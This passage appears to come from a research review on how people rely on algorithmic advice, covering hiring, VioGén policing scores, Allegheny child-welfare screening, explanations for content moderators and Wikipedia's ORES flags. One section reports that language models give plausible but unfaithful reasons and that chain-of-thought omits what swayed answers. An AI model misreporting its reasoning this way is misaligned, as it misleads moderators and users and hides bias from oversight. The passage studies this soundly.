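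Fear of blame also gives operators a reason to follow a tool. They will have to explain themselves if they overrule a correct recommendation, but can blame the software if they follow a wrong one. Green and Chen cite earlier work on automated systems as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions. Yet research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that accountability to others can reduce over-reliance. The effect probably depends on what people must justify. Agreeing is the safe choice when only overrides need a written reason, but operators who may have to defend any decision have a reason to check the advice they accept.

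### Biased advice in hiring

People may follow advice even when they think little of it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people from an online survey platform in the United States screen applicants for 16 jobs with help from simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified candidate of another race, included to disguise the study's purpose.

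Each participant completed four trials, according to the University of Washington, the lead author's institution. Participants received no recommendations in the first trial and neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones in the others. The moderate bias matched biases that the team had measured in real language models, and the severely biased recommendations were all for candidates of one race.

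Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they received no advice or neutral advice. With biased advice, they favoured whichever group the AI favoured. When the bias was severe, their choices followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. The recommendations could still influence some participants who rated them as low in quality or unimportant.

Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the advice did not lead anyone to hire a worse applicant. The harm lies in how the decisions fell across groups. A recruiter choosing between two equally good applicants may sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie, but if the same tool breaks thousands of ties in favour of one race, the result is discrimination. Recruiters asked to check each recommendation would probably miss this pattern, because each choice looks reasonable on its own.

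Some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before they screened the applicants. Taking the test first could make them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. This is encouraging, but the participants were not necessarily recruiters, and the experiment could not show how long such an effect lasts at work.

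### Why people reject right advice

Under-reliance often begins when people see a tool make a mistake. Researchers call the tendency to ignore the tool afterwards *algorithm aversion*. In the studies De-Arteaga and colleagues review, reliance fell when people repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake, and some people preferred human judgement even when evidence clearly showed the algorithm was more accurate. Green and Chen add that people tolerate errors less from algorithms than from other people.

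Moderators are especially likely to get a poor impression of a model, because they rarely see the clear violations that the system removes automatically. A moderator who dismisses a string of absurd flags learns correctly that the queue contains many bad ones, but may then dismiss flags that deserve attention. In the example with 1,000 posts, a moderator who ignored the model's advice would make 33 fewer right decisions.

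Giving people some control over an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to it. In one line of experiments, people knowingly gave up some accuracy for this control. Letting operators adjust a score may therefore make them more willing to use it, but also lead to some bad adjustments.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of over-reliance comes from diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where someone could in principle know the answer. Most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasts of human behaviour, where even the best model is often wrong. By this pattern, content moderation would seem more prone to over-reliance, because it mostly concerns what a post already contains. But the pattern reflects which tasks researchers have studied, and it may not hold in any particular workplace.

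### Advice that fits a prior belief

Over-reliance and aversion are attitudes to the tool, while in selective adherence the response also depends on the particular recommendation. The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

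In their next experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Even a fair model could therefore lead to unfair decisions, because people would accept its unfavourable predictions more readily for some groups than for others.

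When the two researchers repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they did not find this selective pattern. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. The evidence that officials are more likely to follow advice that matches stereotypes is therefore weaker than it appears from the second experiment alone.

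Officials seem to prefer advice that confirms their professional judgement. For *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), researchers showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. *‘Just like I thought’* concludes that officers may use their discretion to correct faulty recommendations, but may also keep their biases despite fair recommendations.

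In a yes-or-no decision, advice doesn't change the choice of someone who follows it only when they already agree, though it may make them more confident in bad decisions. An organisation that sees its staff often agree with the tool might wrongly conclude that they have learned to use it.

In Green and Chen's experiment, when the score was higher than participants' unaided estimates, they moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the score was lower, they moved almost equally for the two groups, by 61% and 60%. Participants also raised their estimate above the score in 30% of cases involving Black defendants and 22% of cases involving white defendants.

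Prejudice does not explain all of this. Participants were more likely to go above the score for defendants with many earlier arrests or convictions, and Black defendants had more of these on average. But the score already reflected the criminal record, so participants were in effect counting it twice. Operators who don't know what goes into a score can easily make this mistake in good faith.

A score can also change which considerations an operator pays attention to. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many public decisions balance risk against other goals, so better predictions need not produce better decisions. The abstract of a NeurIPS talk on their joint work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that people became more averse to risk when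 they saw risk scores. Similarly, a toxicity score could draw a moderator's attention to how rude a comment is and away from whether any rule forbids it.

### The score that Spanish police rarely change

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. It applies statistical weights to questionnaire answers and other case information, then assigns one of five risk levels. Each level has its own protection measures, from basic monitoring to intensive surveillance.

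Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report published in The Star, says officials still put the figure at about 95%.

Many writers treat this figure as proof of over-reliance. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) goes further and describes officers as trusting the score in most cases despite warning signs.

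The 95% figure alone can't establish this. If officers working alone would have chosen the same level in 95% of cases, they may be using the score well. To find out, someone would have to record officers' own assessments before they saw the score, then compare the assessments and the scores with what happened to the women. That comparison would be difficult because police data usually leave out police interventions, as *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) explains. In the data, a dangerous case in which protection worked therefore looks like one that was never dangerous.

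In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. (*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed after an assessment.) If most assessed women are at those two levels, many of the deaths will occur there even when the system ranks cases fairly well. Still, about 14% of women at low risk reported further harm, compared with 8% at negligible risk, so an officer who reads "low" as "safe" would be wrong about one woman in seven.

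Officers may leave the score unchanged for several reasons. Sanz Gallardo points to anchoring, in which officers interpret the woman's account in light of the level on the screen. The level also comes with a preset list of measures, so accepting it is the easiest way to proceed. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when their workload rises, and adds that it is unclear who is responsible for the final decision. If nobody is clearly responsible, an officer has little to gain from raising a score.

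Secrecy may also make the score harder to override. The psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that it was a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose the exact formula. An officer who hears an alarming detail in an interview can't tell how much it has already added to the score, so raising the risk level might correct an omission or count the same detail twice.

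The Spanish government announced an overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Sanz Gallardo says the new version omits the "no risk" category, requires officers to gather qualitative information in interviews, and includes personal protection plans. The interviews could help officers recognise an inaccurate score if the answers reveal facts that the questionnaire misses. Victims often withhold such facts because of fear, economic dependence or their migration status.

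### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show that operators can sometimes recognise bad scores without an explanation. The staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which cases to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of items from public records in a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home is high enough, but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

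The county later discovered that a fault had made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs. Some records, for example, had wrongly come back as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but others were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases in which staff had no choice.

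Staff did use the tool. They still screened in about 45% of cases, probably because the agency could investigate only so many, but their selection changed. They screened in 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, up from 58% before the tool.

Staff also resisted many of the tool's errors. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to send cases that should have had the mandatory label to investigation whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

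The results of the investigations suggest that the screeners had noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the tool had underestimated the risk, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They screened in 57% of the cases that were labelled mandatory by mistake for investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides, though some of these families probably had serious problems even if their correct score was below the threshold.

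The recalculated score is what the model would have produced from correct data, and it could still be wrong about the child. The study therefore shows that staff could compensate for faulty inputs. Noticing when a model's output is wrong despite accurate inputs is a different skill, and it is the one a moderator needs when a model misclassifies a post because of its dialect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed with the county's staff what might explain the result. The screeners could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, so they had correct information even when the tool did not, and they had time to inspect it. The tool's designers expected them to treat the score as one factor among several. They were free to disagree with it, though in the most serious cases they needed a supervisor's approval. Because the study was retrospective, it could not test these explanations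 separately.

Access to independent information seems the most convincing of them, because it also helps explain the results of the other studies. Green and Chen's participants had almost no information that the model lacked, and they usually made predictions worse when they departed from its scores. Wilson and colleagues gave people equally qualified candidates, so reading the résumés more carefully would not have revealed a better choice. The Dianping participants could not check the evidence from either side, and some of them trusted links that did not work. A moderator who sees only the text the model has already scored is in a similar position, unless they have knowledge of the dialect or the community that the model lacks.

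The Allegheny screeners also had the advantage of having learned to judge calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined later, and had never worked without the tool, would catch the same errors. They could not answer this with their data, which end in December 2017.

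## Whether explanations help moderators decide better

The Allegheny screeners could resist wrong scores because they had their own information about each family. Most moderators have much less information, so a common proposal is to give them explanations to help them recognise and overrule flags made for bad reasons. An *explanation* is anything shown with an output to account for it, from a highlighted word to a written paragraph. Experiments only partly support this proposal, and the results depend heavily on who or what wrote the explanation.

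### Four explanations of one post

Suppose a model flags this invented post: "A Roma family has moved in next door. Count your bikes." The post contains no slur or swear word, but it is offensive because it implies that Roma people steal. Software could explain the flag in at least four ways.

| Type of explanation | What the moderator sees | What the moderator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
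| Highlighted words | "Roma" in red | Why the word is a problem in this post |
| Cited rule | "Hate speech: content that demeans people because of their ethnicity" | Which part of the post demeans anyone |
| Tagged spans | "Roma family" marked as the target, "Count your bikes" marked as derogatory | What the second sentence implies |
| Free-text reason | "Implies that Roma people are thieves" | Whether this reading is right |

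Highlights show which words most affected the score. They can be found by removing words and measuring how much the score changes, or by building a model that first selects some of the words and then predicts from those alone. Neither method tells the moderator why those words affected the score.

A cited rule is the easiest of the four kinds of explanation to produce, because a program needs only the category label to look up the standard text. Every post in the category therefore gets the same explanation. Tagged spans link particular words in the post to particular parts of the rule, so a moderator can check each link. A free-text reason can also include something that appears nowhere in the post, which matters when the offence is only implied.

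### Highlights and the text around them

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They first had 108 online workers rate 96 comments, with 54 workers rating each half. Another 480 workers then predicted, for 48 comments each, what share of the raters had called the comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more than three quarters. They earned five cents for each right answer.

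The study split the 480 people into six groups of 80. One group saw only the comments, a second also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the comments with highlights but no prediction. The other three groups each saw the prediction with a different kind of highlight: all the text the model had relied on, only the most telling passage, or single words that a simpler program treated as toxic in any context.

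Carton and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that the model had misjudged. The model put only 37.5% of the chosen comments in the right band, compared with 86% in the collection they came from. This makes the experiment a stricter test than most, because when a model is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model. In this experiment the model was usually wrong, so highlights could help only by showing people which predictions to reject.

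People who saw only the comments chose the right band 54.4% of the time, and their choice matched the model's 43% of the time. Seeing the prediction raised agreement to 54%, but accuracy was 52.5%, a difference from the first group that could easily be chance. Adding full highlights barely changed either figure, and the other two kinds of highlights did no better. In terms of the switching formula, people gave way to wrong predictions about as readily as to right ones, and the highlights did not help them tell the two apart. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

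Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. In 27.6% of judgements made without a prediction or highlights, people underestimated how many raters had called the comment toxic, and in 17.9% they overestimated it. With highlights alone, underestimates rose to 35.3% and overestimates fell to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic passages elsewhere in the comment.

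People also seem to have assumed that a comment without highlights was safe. Explanations made them more inclined to accept predictions of low toxicity, where the model highlighted little or nothing, and more inclined to disagree with predictions of high toxicity, where it had something to highlight. Moderators could miss a text like the bicycle post because it has no offensive word to highlight. A moderator who opens it after a user's complaint and sees no highlights may take that as a sign that the complaint is groundless.

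The clearest benefit of the highlights was speed. Showing the prediction without them lengthened the average judgement from 10.2 to 11.9 seconds, presumably because people had to reconcile the prediction with their own view. Adding full highlights brought the time back to about 10 seconds. This saving may not be worthwhile if it comes from reading less of the comment. Carton and colleagues suggest that when time is not a concern, showing no explanation may sometimes be better, because people then have to work through any disagreement with the prediction themselves.

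### Reasons in plain words

Free-text reasons should help moderators more on posts where the offence is only implied. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 online workers to act as moderators for 30 posts. Ten were easy. The other twenty, ten toxic and ten harmless, were hard posts that a toxicity classifier had got wrong. The researchers kept a hard post only if at least two of them agreed that it had a clear answer.

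Some participants saw no explanation, others saw only the name of the group the post was about, and the rest saw full reasons written by either the researchers or the language model GPT-3.5. For a toxic post, the reason included the group's name and an explicit statement of the stereotype. For a harmless post, the reason might be that the writer was swearing about the weather and not about anyone's identity.

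The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 points on the hard harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts, and the true gain may be smaller. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the four possible decisions to toxic or harmless, people judged 64.1% of the hard toxic posts correctly with the researchers' explanations and 56.4% with the model's. If the 7.2-point gain is on the same scale, people without explanations scored 56.9%, so the model's explanations added nothing.

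The likely cause is that only six of the model's ten explanations for these posts were correct. For one post with a stereotype about transgender people, about 40% of participants made the right decision without help and about 60% did so with the model's explanation. For another post, an equally fluent explanation wrongly described an implicitly toxic statement as harmless, and the share who decided correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%.

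A platform could not expect the 7.2-point gain from better software either, because the researchers knew the right answer to every post before they wrote their reasons, and a sentence such as "Implies that Roma people are thieves" reveals the answer. No group in the experiment saw a correct verdict without a reason, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning. People who were shown a correct reason still got more than a third of the hard toxic posts wrong. Some of them may have understood the reason but disagreed with the standard, since more liberal participants scored higher than more conservative ones.

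Explanations also slowed decisions, adding four to five seconds to a median of 10.6 seconds. Reading does not account for all of the delay, because naming only the group, in a word or two, still added about four seconds. People who saw only the group were also more likely to describe the task as mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those who saw full reasons), probably because they had to work out how the group related to the post. Zhang and colleagues consider some delay justified because they wanted people to think harder, but they suggest reserving explanations for difficult posts.

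### Rules and tags at Snapchat

Both of these experiments used online workers, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, studied 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with spans of the post tagged. The order of the conditions varied between moderators, who knew they were being timed.

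The moderators spent about 18 seconds on each post on average. Quoting the rule did not measurably change that time, while tagging spans cut it by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. Over 1,000 posts, that saves 22 minutes out of roughly five hours. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

The quoted rules had no effect because these moderators already knew the policy and learned from the text only which category someone had chosen. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rules only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored them. Tagged spans save some of the work of finding the target and the insult in the post. 60% of moderators used the tags consistently, and 84% said they preferred them.

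Individual results varied a good deal around the average. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags, thirteen showed no significant change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all seen the tags in their first 800 posts, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar material. A platform that measured the effect of tags in the first week might therefore conclude that they did harm.

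Calabrese and colleagues took the tags from PLEAD, a collection of 3,535 posts that people had annotated, rather than generating them with a model. The best available model scored only about 53% on a combined measure of precision and recall for such annotations, and the researchers argued that explanations with so many errors would not show how useful correct ones are. They deliberately included some errors in each condition, where 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, 10% were hateful but had wrong explanations, and 10% were harmless but presented as violations.

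One of the harmless posts reads, "Women like me are scum? Shut up." In the original annotation, a tag on "Shut up" shows that the writer rejects the insult. The researchers removed this tag and left the ones that marked women as the target of a dehumanising comparison. The words still highlighted were all in the post, but the explanation now supported the wrong decision. A moderator could catch the error only by reading the untagged words.

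The moderators' accuracy on harmless posts and on posts with wrong explanations did not differ significantly from their accuracy without explanations. This is encouraging about experienced staff, but four in five of the explanations they saw were correct. If a model got half its tags wrong, moderators might start to ignore them, or checking them might take longer than the 1.34 seconds the tags save.

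The accuracy figures are also weak because they measure agreement with crowdworkers' annotations, adapted to Snapchat's policy. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%, but some of their "mistakes" may have been cases where they knew the policy better than the annotators did. If explanations had helped moderators apply the policy correctly in such cases, their measured accuracy would have fallen.

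### Arguments on more than one side

Each of the explanations so far supports a single answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with one that presents arguments for and against several answers. The 450 participants were members of the public in Germany, not moderators. They used an imitation social network to report illegal posts, which required them to choose the part of German criminal law that each post violated.

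Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. A third of the participants had no AI help, a third saw one suggested legal category with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against the possible categories, with none selected in advance. For people with help, the AI was right about one of the two illegal posts and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the group that saw arguments on both sides still got stronger supporting arguments for a wrong category than for its rivals, so they had to reject the category with the stronger arguments to answer correctly.

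When the AI was wrong, 74% of the people who saw arguments for and against chose the right category, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggestion. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the arguments also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision when the AI was right, compared with 204 seconds for those who saw one suggestion.

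These figures allow a rough estimate of when the slower design is worthwhile. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the expected accuracy of each design is

arguments for and against = 0.82a + 0.74(1 − a)

single suggestion = 0.867a + 0.46(1 − a)

The arguments and the single suggestion would lead to equally many correct decisions if the AI were right about 86% of the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the arguments would give about 80% correct decisions and the single suggestion about 74%. With one that is right 95% of the time, the single suggestion would do better by about three percentage points. The exact break-even point is uncertain because the experiment did not establish that the single suggestion is better when the AI is right. People who rarely see the AI make errors may also become less alert to them, which would favour the arguments even with a very accurate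 AI.

The kind of error also affected accuracy. Sekwenz and colleagues tested suggestions that were irrelevant, too broad, or near misses, such as incitement to crime for a post that was really incitement to hatred. Near misses reduced accuracy the most, and irrelevant suggestions the least. Arguments on both sides helped less against irrelevant suggestions, which people could often reject anyway. Better models may therefore not make oversight easier, because a model that no longer makes absurd mistakes may still make plausible ones.

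Participants also had to write down why each post was illegal. Two trained coders rated these statements and found no reliable difference between the three groups. People who had read arguments for and against several categories made better choices, but their justifications were no better. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that improving the statements would require help with the writing itself, for example by pointing out which legal element the user has not yet addressed. The form in the experiment already asked for those elements, which may have raised everyone's statements to a similar standard.

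### Why a model's stated reason may not be its real one

People wrote the explanations in the two studies where explanations helped most with hate speech and toxicity. The researchers' reasons in BIASX and the tags at Snapchat were hints about the post, not explanations of a model's output, and moderators could use them because they could check them against the text. By contrast, the full highlights that Carton and colleagues tested came from the model whose prediction people saw, and they did not improve accuracy.

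A language model can now write a reason for any verdict. Researchers call such a reason *plausible* if it sounds convincing and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the verdict. Language models easily produce plausible reasons because they write them like any other text, choosing each word to fit what came before. After the verdict "hate speech", for example, a sentence about stereotypes is a natural continuation, whether or not a stereotype influenced the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that these explanations come from genuine introspection. It also points out that asking a model for an explanation can change its verdict.

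An explanation can match a model's label without giving the actual reason for it. In tests for *SMARTER* (2025), which trains language models to detect toxicity and explain their labels, more than 96% of the explanations were consistent with the label. But a model that flagged the bicycle post only because it contains the word "Roma" could still write "Implies that Roma people are thieves", which would also be consistent with the label.

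A better test is to change the post. If the second sentence were "Bring them a cake", a model that really objected to the accusation of theft would no longer flag it. If the model still did, its stated reason would be a poor guide to what it does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 language models on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Another model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one case and had to guess its answer to a similar one. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of faithfulness was

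(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the explanation has removed 30% of the mistakes.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the mistakes, depending on the model that wrote them. A model's explanations of its own answers were also more useful than explanations from other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answers. They therefore seem to contain some information that other models could not supply.

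However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Mayne and colleagues studied neither moderation decisions nor human readers, so the percentages may not apply to moderators. But a moderator who reads a reason like GPT-5.2's cannot tell that it is misleading, because the contradiction appears only in a second case they never see.

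Evidence from toxicity itself is less encouraging. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked four openly available models whether posts were toxic and why, then questioned them about their reasons. If a model had called a post toxic, the researchers showed it each of its reasons separately and asked whether that reason was enough. The models' first answers were plausible, but their later answers were often inconsistent with them and sometimes irrelevant. The standard is debatable, since two weak signs can together justify a verdict that neither would justify alone, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, an explanation is not a firm basis for removing a post if the model's answer to a follow-up question is inconsistent with it.

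The wording of a model's explanation can also come from its instructions. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, asked models whether slurs in 300 posts were reclaimed or derogatory, with and without definitions of the two uses. Models given the definitions repeated words from them when explaining both verdicts. "Reclamatory", a word from the instructions, even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory. With the definitions, several models' verdicts moved closer to the judgements of people from the communities concerned, but two models' verdicts moved further away. A platform that puts its policy in the instructions will probably get explanations that sound like its policy, and moderators could mistake the familiar wording for evidence that the model applied the rule properly.

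Even an accurate quotation from the rules may support only one of several defensible answers. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, had models apply the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and cite the parts they relied on. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. One labelled a crude remark about Christ "intolerance", emphasising the attack on Christians, while the other labelled it "rude", emphasising the language. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, one model more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions.

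Two of the researchers then judged which model's citations better supported its decision. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A moderator who saw either citation alone might well have found it persuasive. A moderator who saw both would at least see that the rule leaves room for doubt, much as the arguments for and against showed in the reporting experiment.

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Moderators could learn more from this reasoning than from the answer alone, but it is not a complete record of what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that when a misleading hint had swayed such models, 55% of their visible answers left out an influence that the hidden reasoning mentioned. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports mismatches between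 written reasoning and answers even on ordinary questions without planted hints.

How much this matters depends on what the moderator uses the reason for. Pointing out the suggestion of theft may be enough to help a moderator decide about the bicycle post, because they can reread the two sentences and agree or disagree, whatever caused the flag. But an unfaithful reason is a bad basis for deciding how far to trust the next flag, and it can conceal bias. If a model over-flags African-American English but gives "aggressive tone" as the reason each time, moderators may never notice the pattern. An unfaithful reason also misinforms a user who asks why the software flagged their post. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people overconfident in a model's decisions.

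### Crowdworkers and professionals

Written reasons changed what crowdworkers decided, for better or worse, while quoted rules and tags left the accuracy of Snapchat's professional moderators about the same. This fits the difference in their experience, since someone who has just learned a set of rules has more to gain from a good explanation and is less able to spot a bad one. Calabrese and colleagues expected smaller effects on moderators who know the policy by heart, and they cite earlier research in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

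These studies are hard to compare because their tasks differed as much as their participants. Carton and colleagues asked participants to predict other people's opinions without showing them the surrounding conversation, and they acknowledge that this is far from real moderation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult posts. The Snapchat moderators judged mostly hateful posts from a research collection, and nearly half of them said these differed from their usual work. None of these experiments gave professionals free-text reasons written by a model, the kind of explanation platforms can now produce most easily.

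A platform therefore shouldn't expect its experienced staff to match the 7.2-point gain from BIASX, or assume from the Snapchat result that wrong explanations are harmless to new recruits. Trainees and volunteers who moderate small forums may be more like the crowdworkers. They could learn from correct explanations but are also the most likely to be misled by wrong ones.

Experienced moderators may need a different sort of explanation. When Calabrese and colleagues asked what made them unsure in their regular work, the moderators named slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and a lack of cultural context. Tagged spans don't supply the missing meanings or context. A note that a word is an insult in one country and a term of affection in another would help, even if it explained nothing about the model.

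## Algorithmic flags and volunteer moderators on Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides evidence from real work, whereas the experiments on advice and explanations used tasks that researchers had designed. Its volunteer moderators see coloured flags beside recent edits, with no reasons given, and the site publicly records what they do next. Researchers have used those records to measure how much a flag changes moderators' decisions.

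Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most changes appear immediately. Volunteers check them afterwards and *revert* the bad ones, restoring an earlier version of the page. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the servers, leaves almost all of these decisions to the volunteers. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) estimates that checking all 290,000 daily edits across every language, at ten a minute, would take 483 hours a day. A model that could safely set aside 90% of the edits would reduce this to about 48 hours.

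### How scores became coloured flags

ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, was Wikimedia's system for scoring edits. Its "damaging" model gave each edit a score from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it harmed the article. The model learned from edits that volunteers had labelled and from edits by established editors, which its developers assumed were harmless. The model added up the results of many small decision trees, so a volunteer could not easily have worked out why an edit got its score.

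An interface called RCFilters turned the scores into colored flags on the page that lists recent changes. Yellow meant that an edit might be damaging, orange that it was likely to be, and red that it was very likely to be. The yellow threshold was low enough to catch most damage but also produced many false flags, while the red threshold was high. One setting of the English model flagged about 12% of all edits and caught 75% of the damaging ones, but only about a fifth of its flags were right.

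The same line of the list showed who had made the edit. Editors without an account appeared under their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A registered editor's name appeared in red if they had not created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, which usually meant they were new. These clues are useful because newcomers and unregistered editors cause more trouble on average. But the clues also lead to *overprofiling*, in which moderators concentrate on people who look suspicious and overlook the same behaviour by everyone else.

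### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

Moderators would revert flagged edits more often than unflagged ones even if they never saw the flags, because flagged edits are worse on average. To isolate the effect of the flag, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits scored just above a threshold with edits scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 0.30, an edit scored 0.31 gets a flag and one scored 0.29 does not, although the two are about equally likely to be damaging. A sudden jump in reverts at 0.30 is therefore probably due to the flag.

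The data came from 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. The thresholds differed between editions and changed over time, so the researchers used server logs to reconstruct which ones applied when each edit was made. They kept edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and excluded edits by bots. They counted a revert if someone other than the original editor made it within 48 hours. Their model was

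log(P / (1 − P)) = w + a·d + τ·F + b·d·F

where P is the probability of a revert, w is the usual level for that language edition, d is the score minus the threshold, and F is 1 for flagged edits and 0 for others. The terms with d allow for the fact that edits with higher scores are somewhat worse. What remains is τ, the jump at the threshold.

The method would fail if editors could fine-tune their edits to score just under a threshold, which seems unlikely, or if something other than the flag changed at the same score. On some editions, bots reverted edits that crossed the red threshold, so the results for red flags are less reliable. The study provides little evidence about edits far from a threshold. An attempt to compare moderation before and after the introduction of ORES failed because revert rates varied too much over time.

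### What the flags changed

The flags had a large effect. On English Wikipedia, moderators reverted between 5.5% and 5.8% of edits just below the yellow threshold and about 17% of those just above it. The rate rose from about 25% to about 47% at the orange threshold and from about 73% to 80% at the red one.

These jumps do not measure over-reliance, because a flag both draws attention to an edit and suggests that it is bad, and the study measures the two effects together. Some of the extra reverts may come from volunteers who read the edit and judged it for themselves. The switching formula from the earlier experiments may not apply here, because it assumes that a person has formed a view of the item, and many unflagged edits on Wikipedia may never get a second look.

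The effect also depended on who had made the edit.

| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

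Without a flag, moderators were more than twice as likely to revert an unregistered editor's edit as a registered editor's edit with a similar score. At the orange threshold, the flag narrowed that gap from 18 percentage points to about 6. It increased reverts for both groups, but more for registered editors. At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, but far fewer edits had scores in that range.

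The narrowing is surprising because ORES was biased against unregistered editors. It overestimated the risk that their edits were damaging, so at the same score, their edits were on average less harmful than those of registered editors. Reverting both groups at the same rate for a given score would therefore still be too harsh on unregistered editors, though less harsh than the rates without flags.

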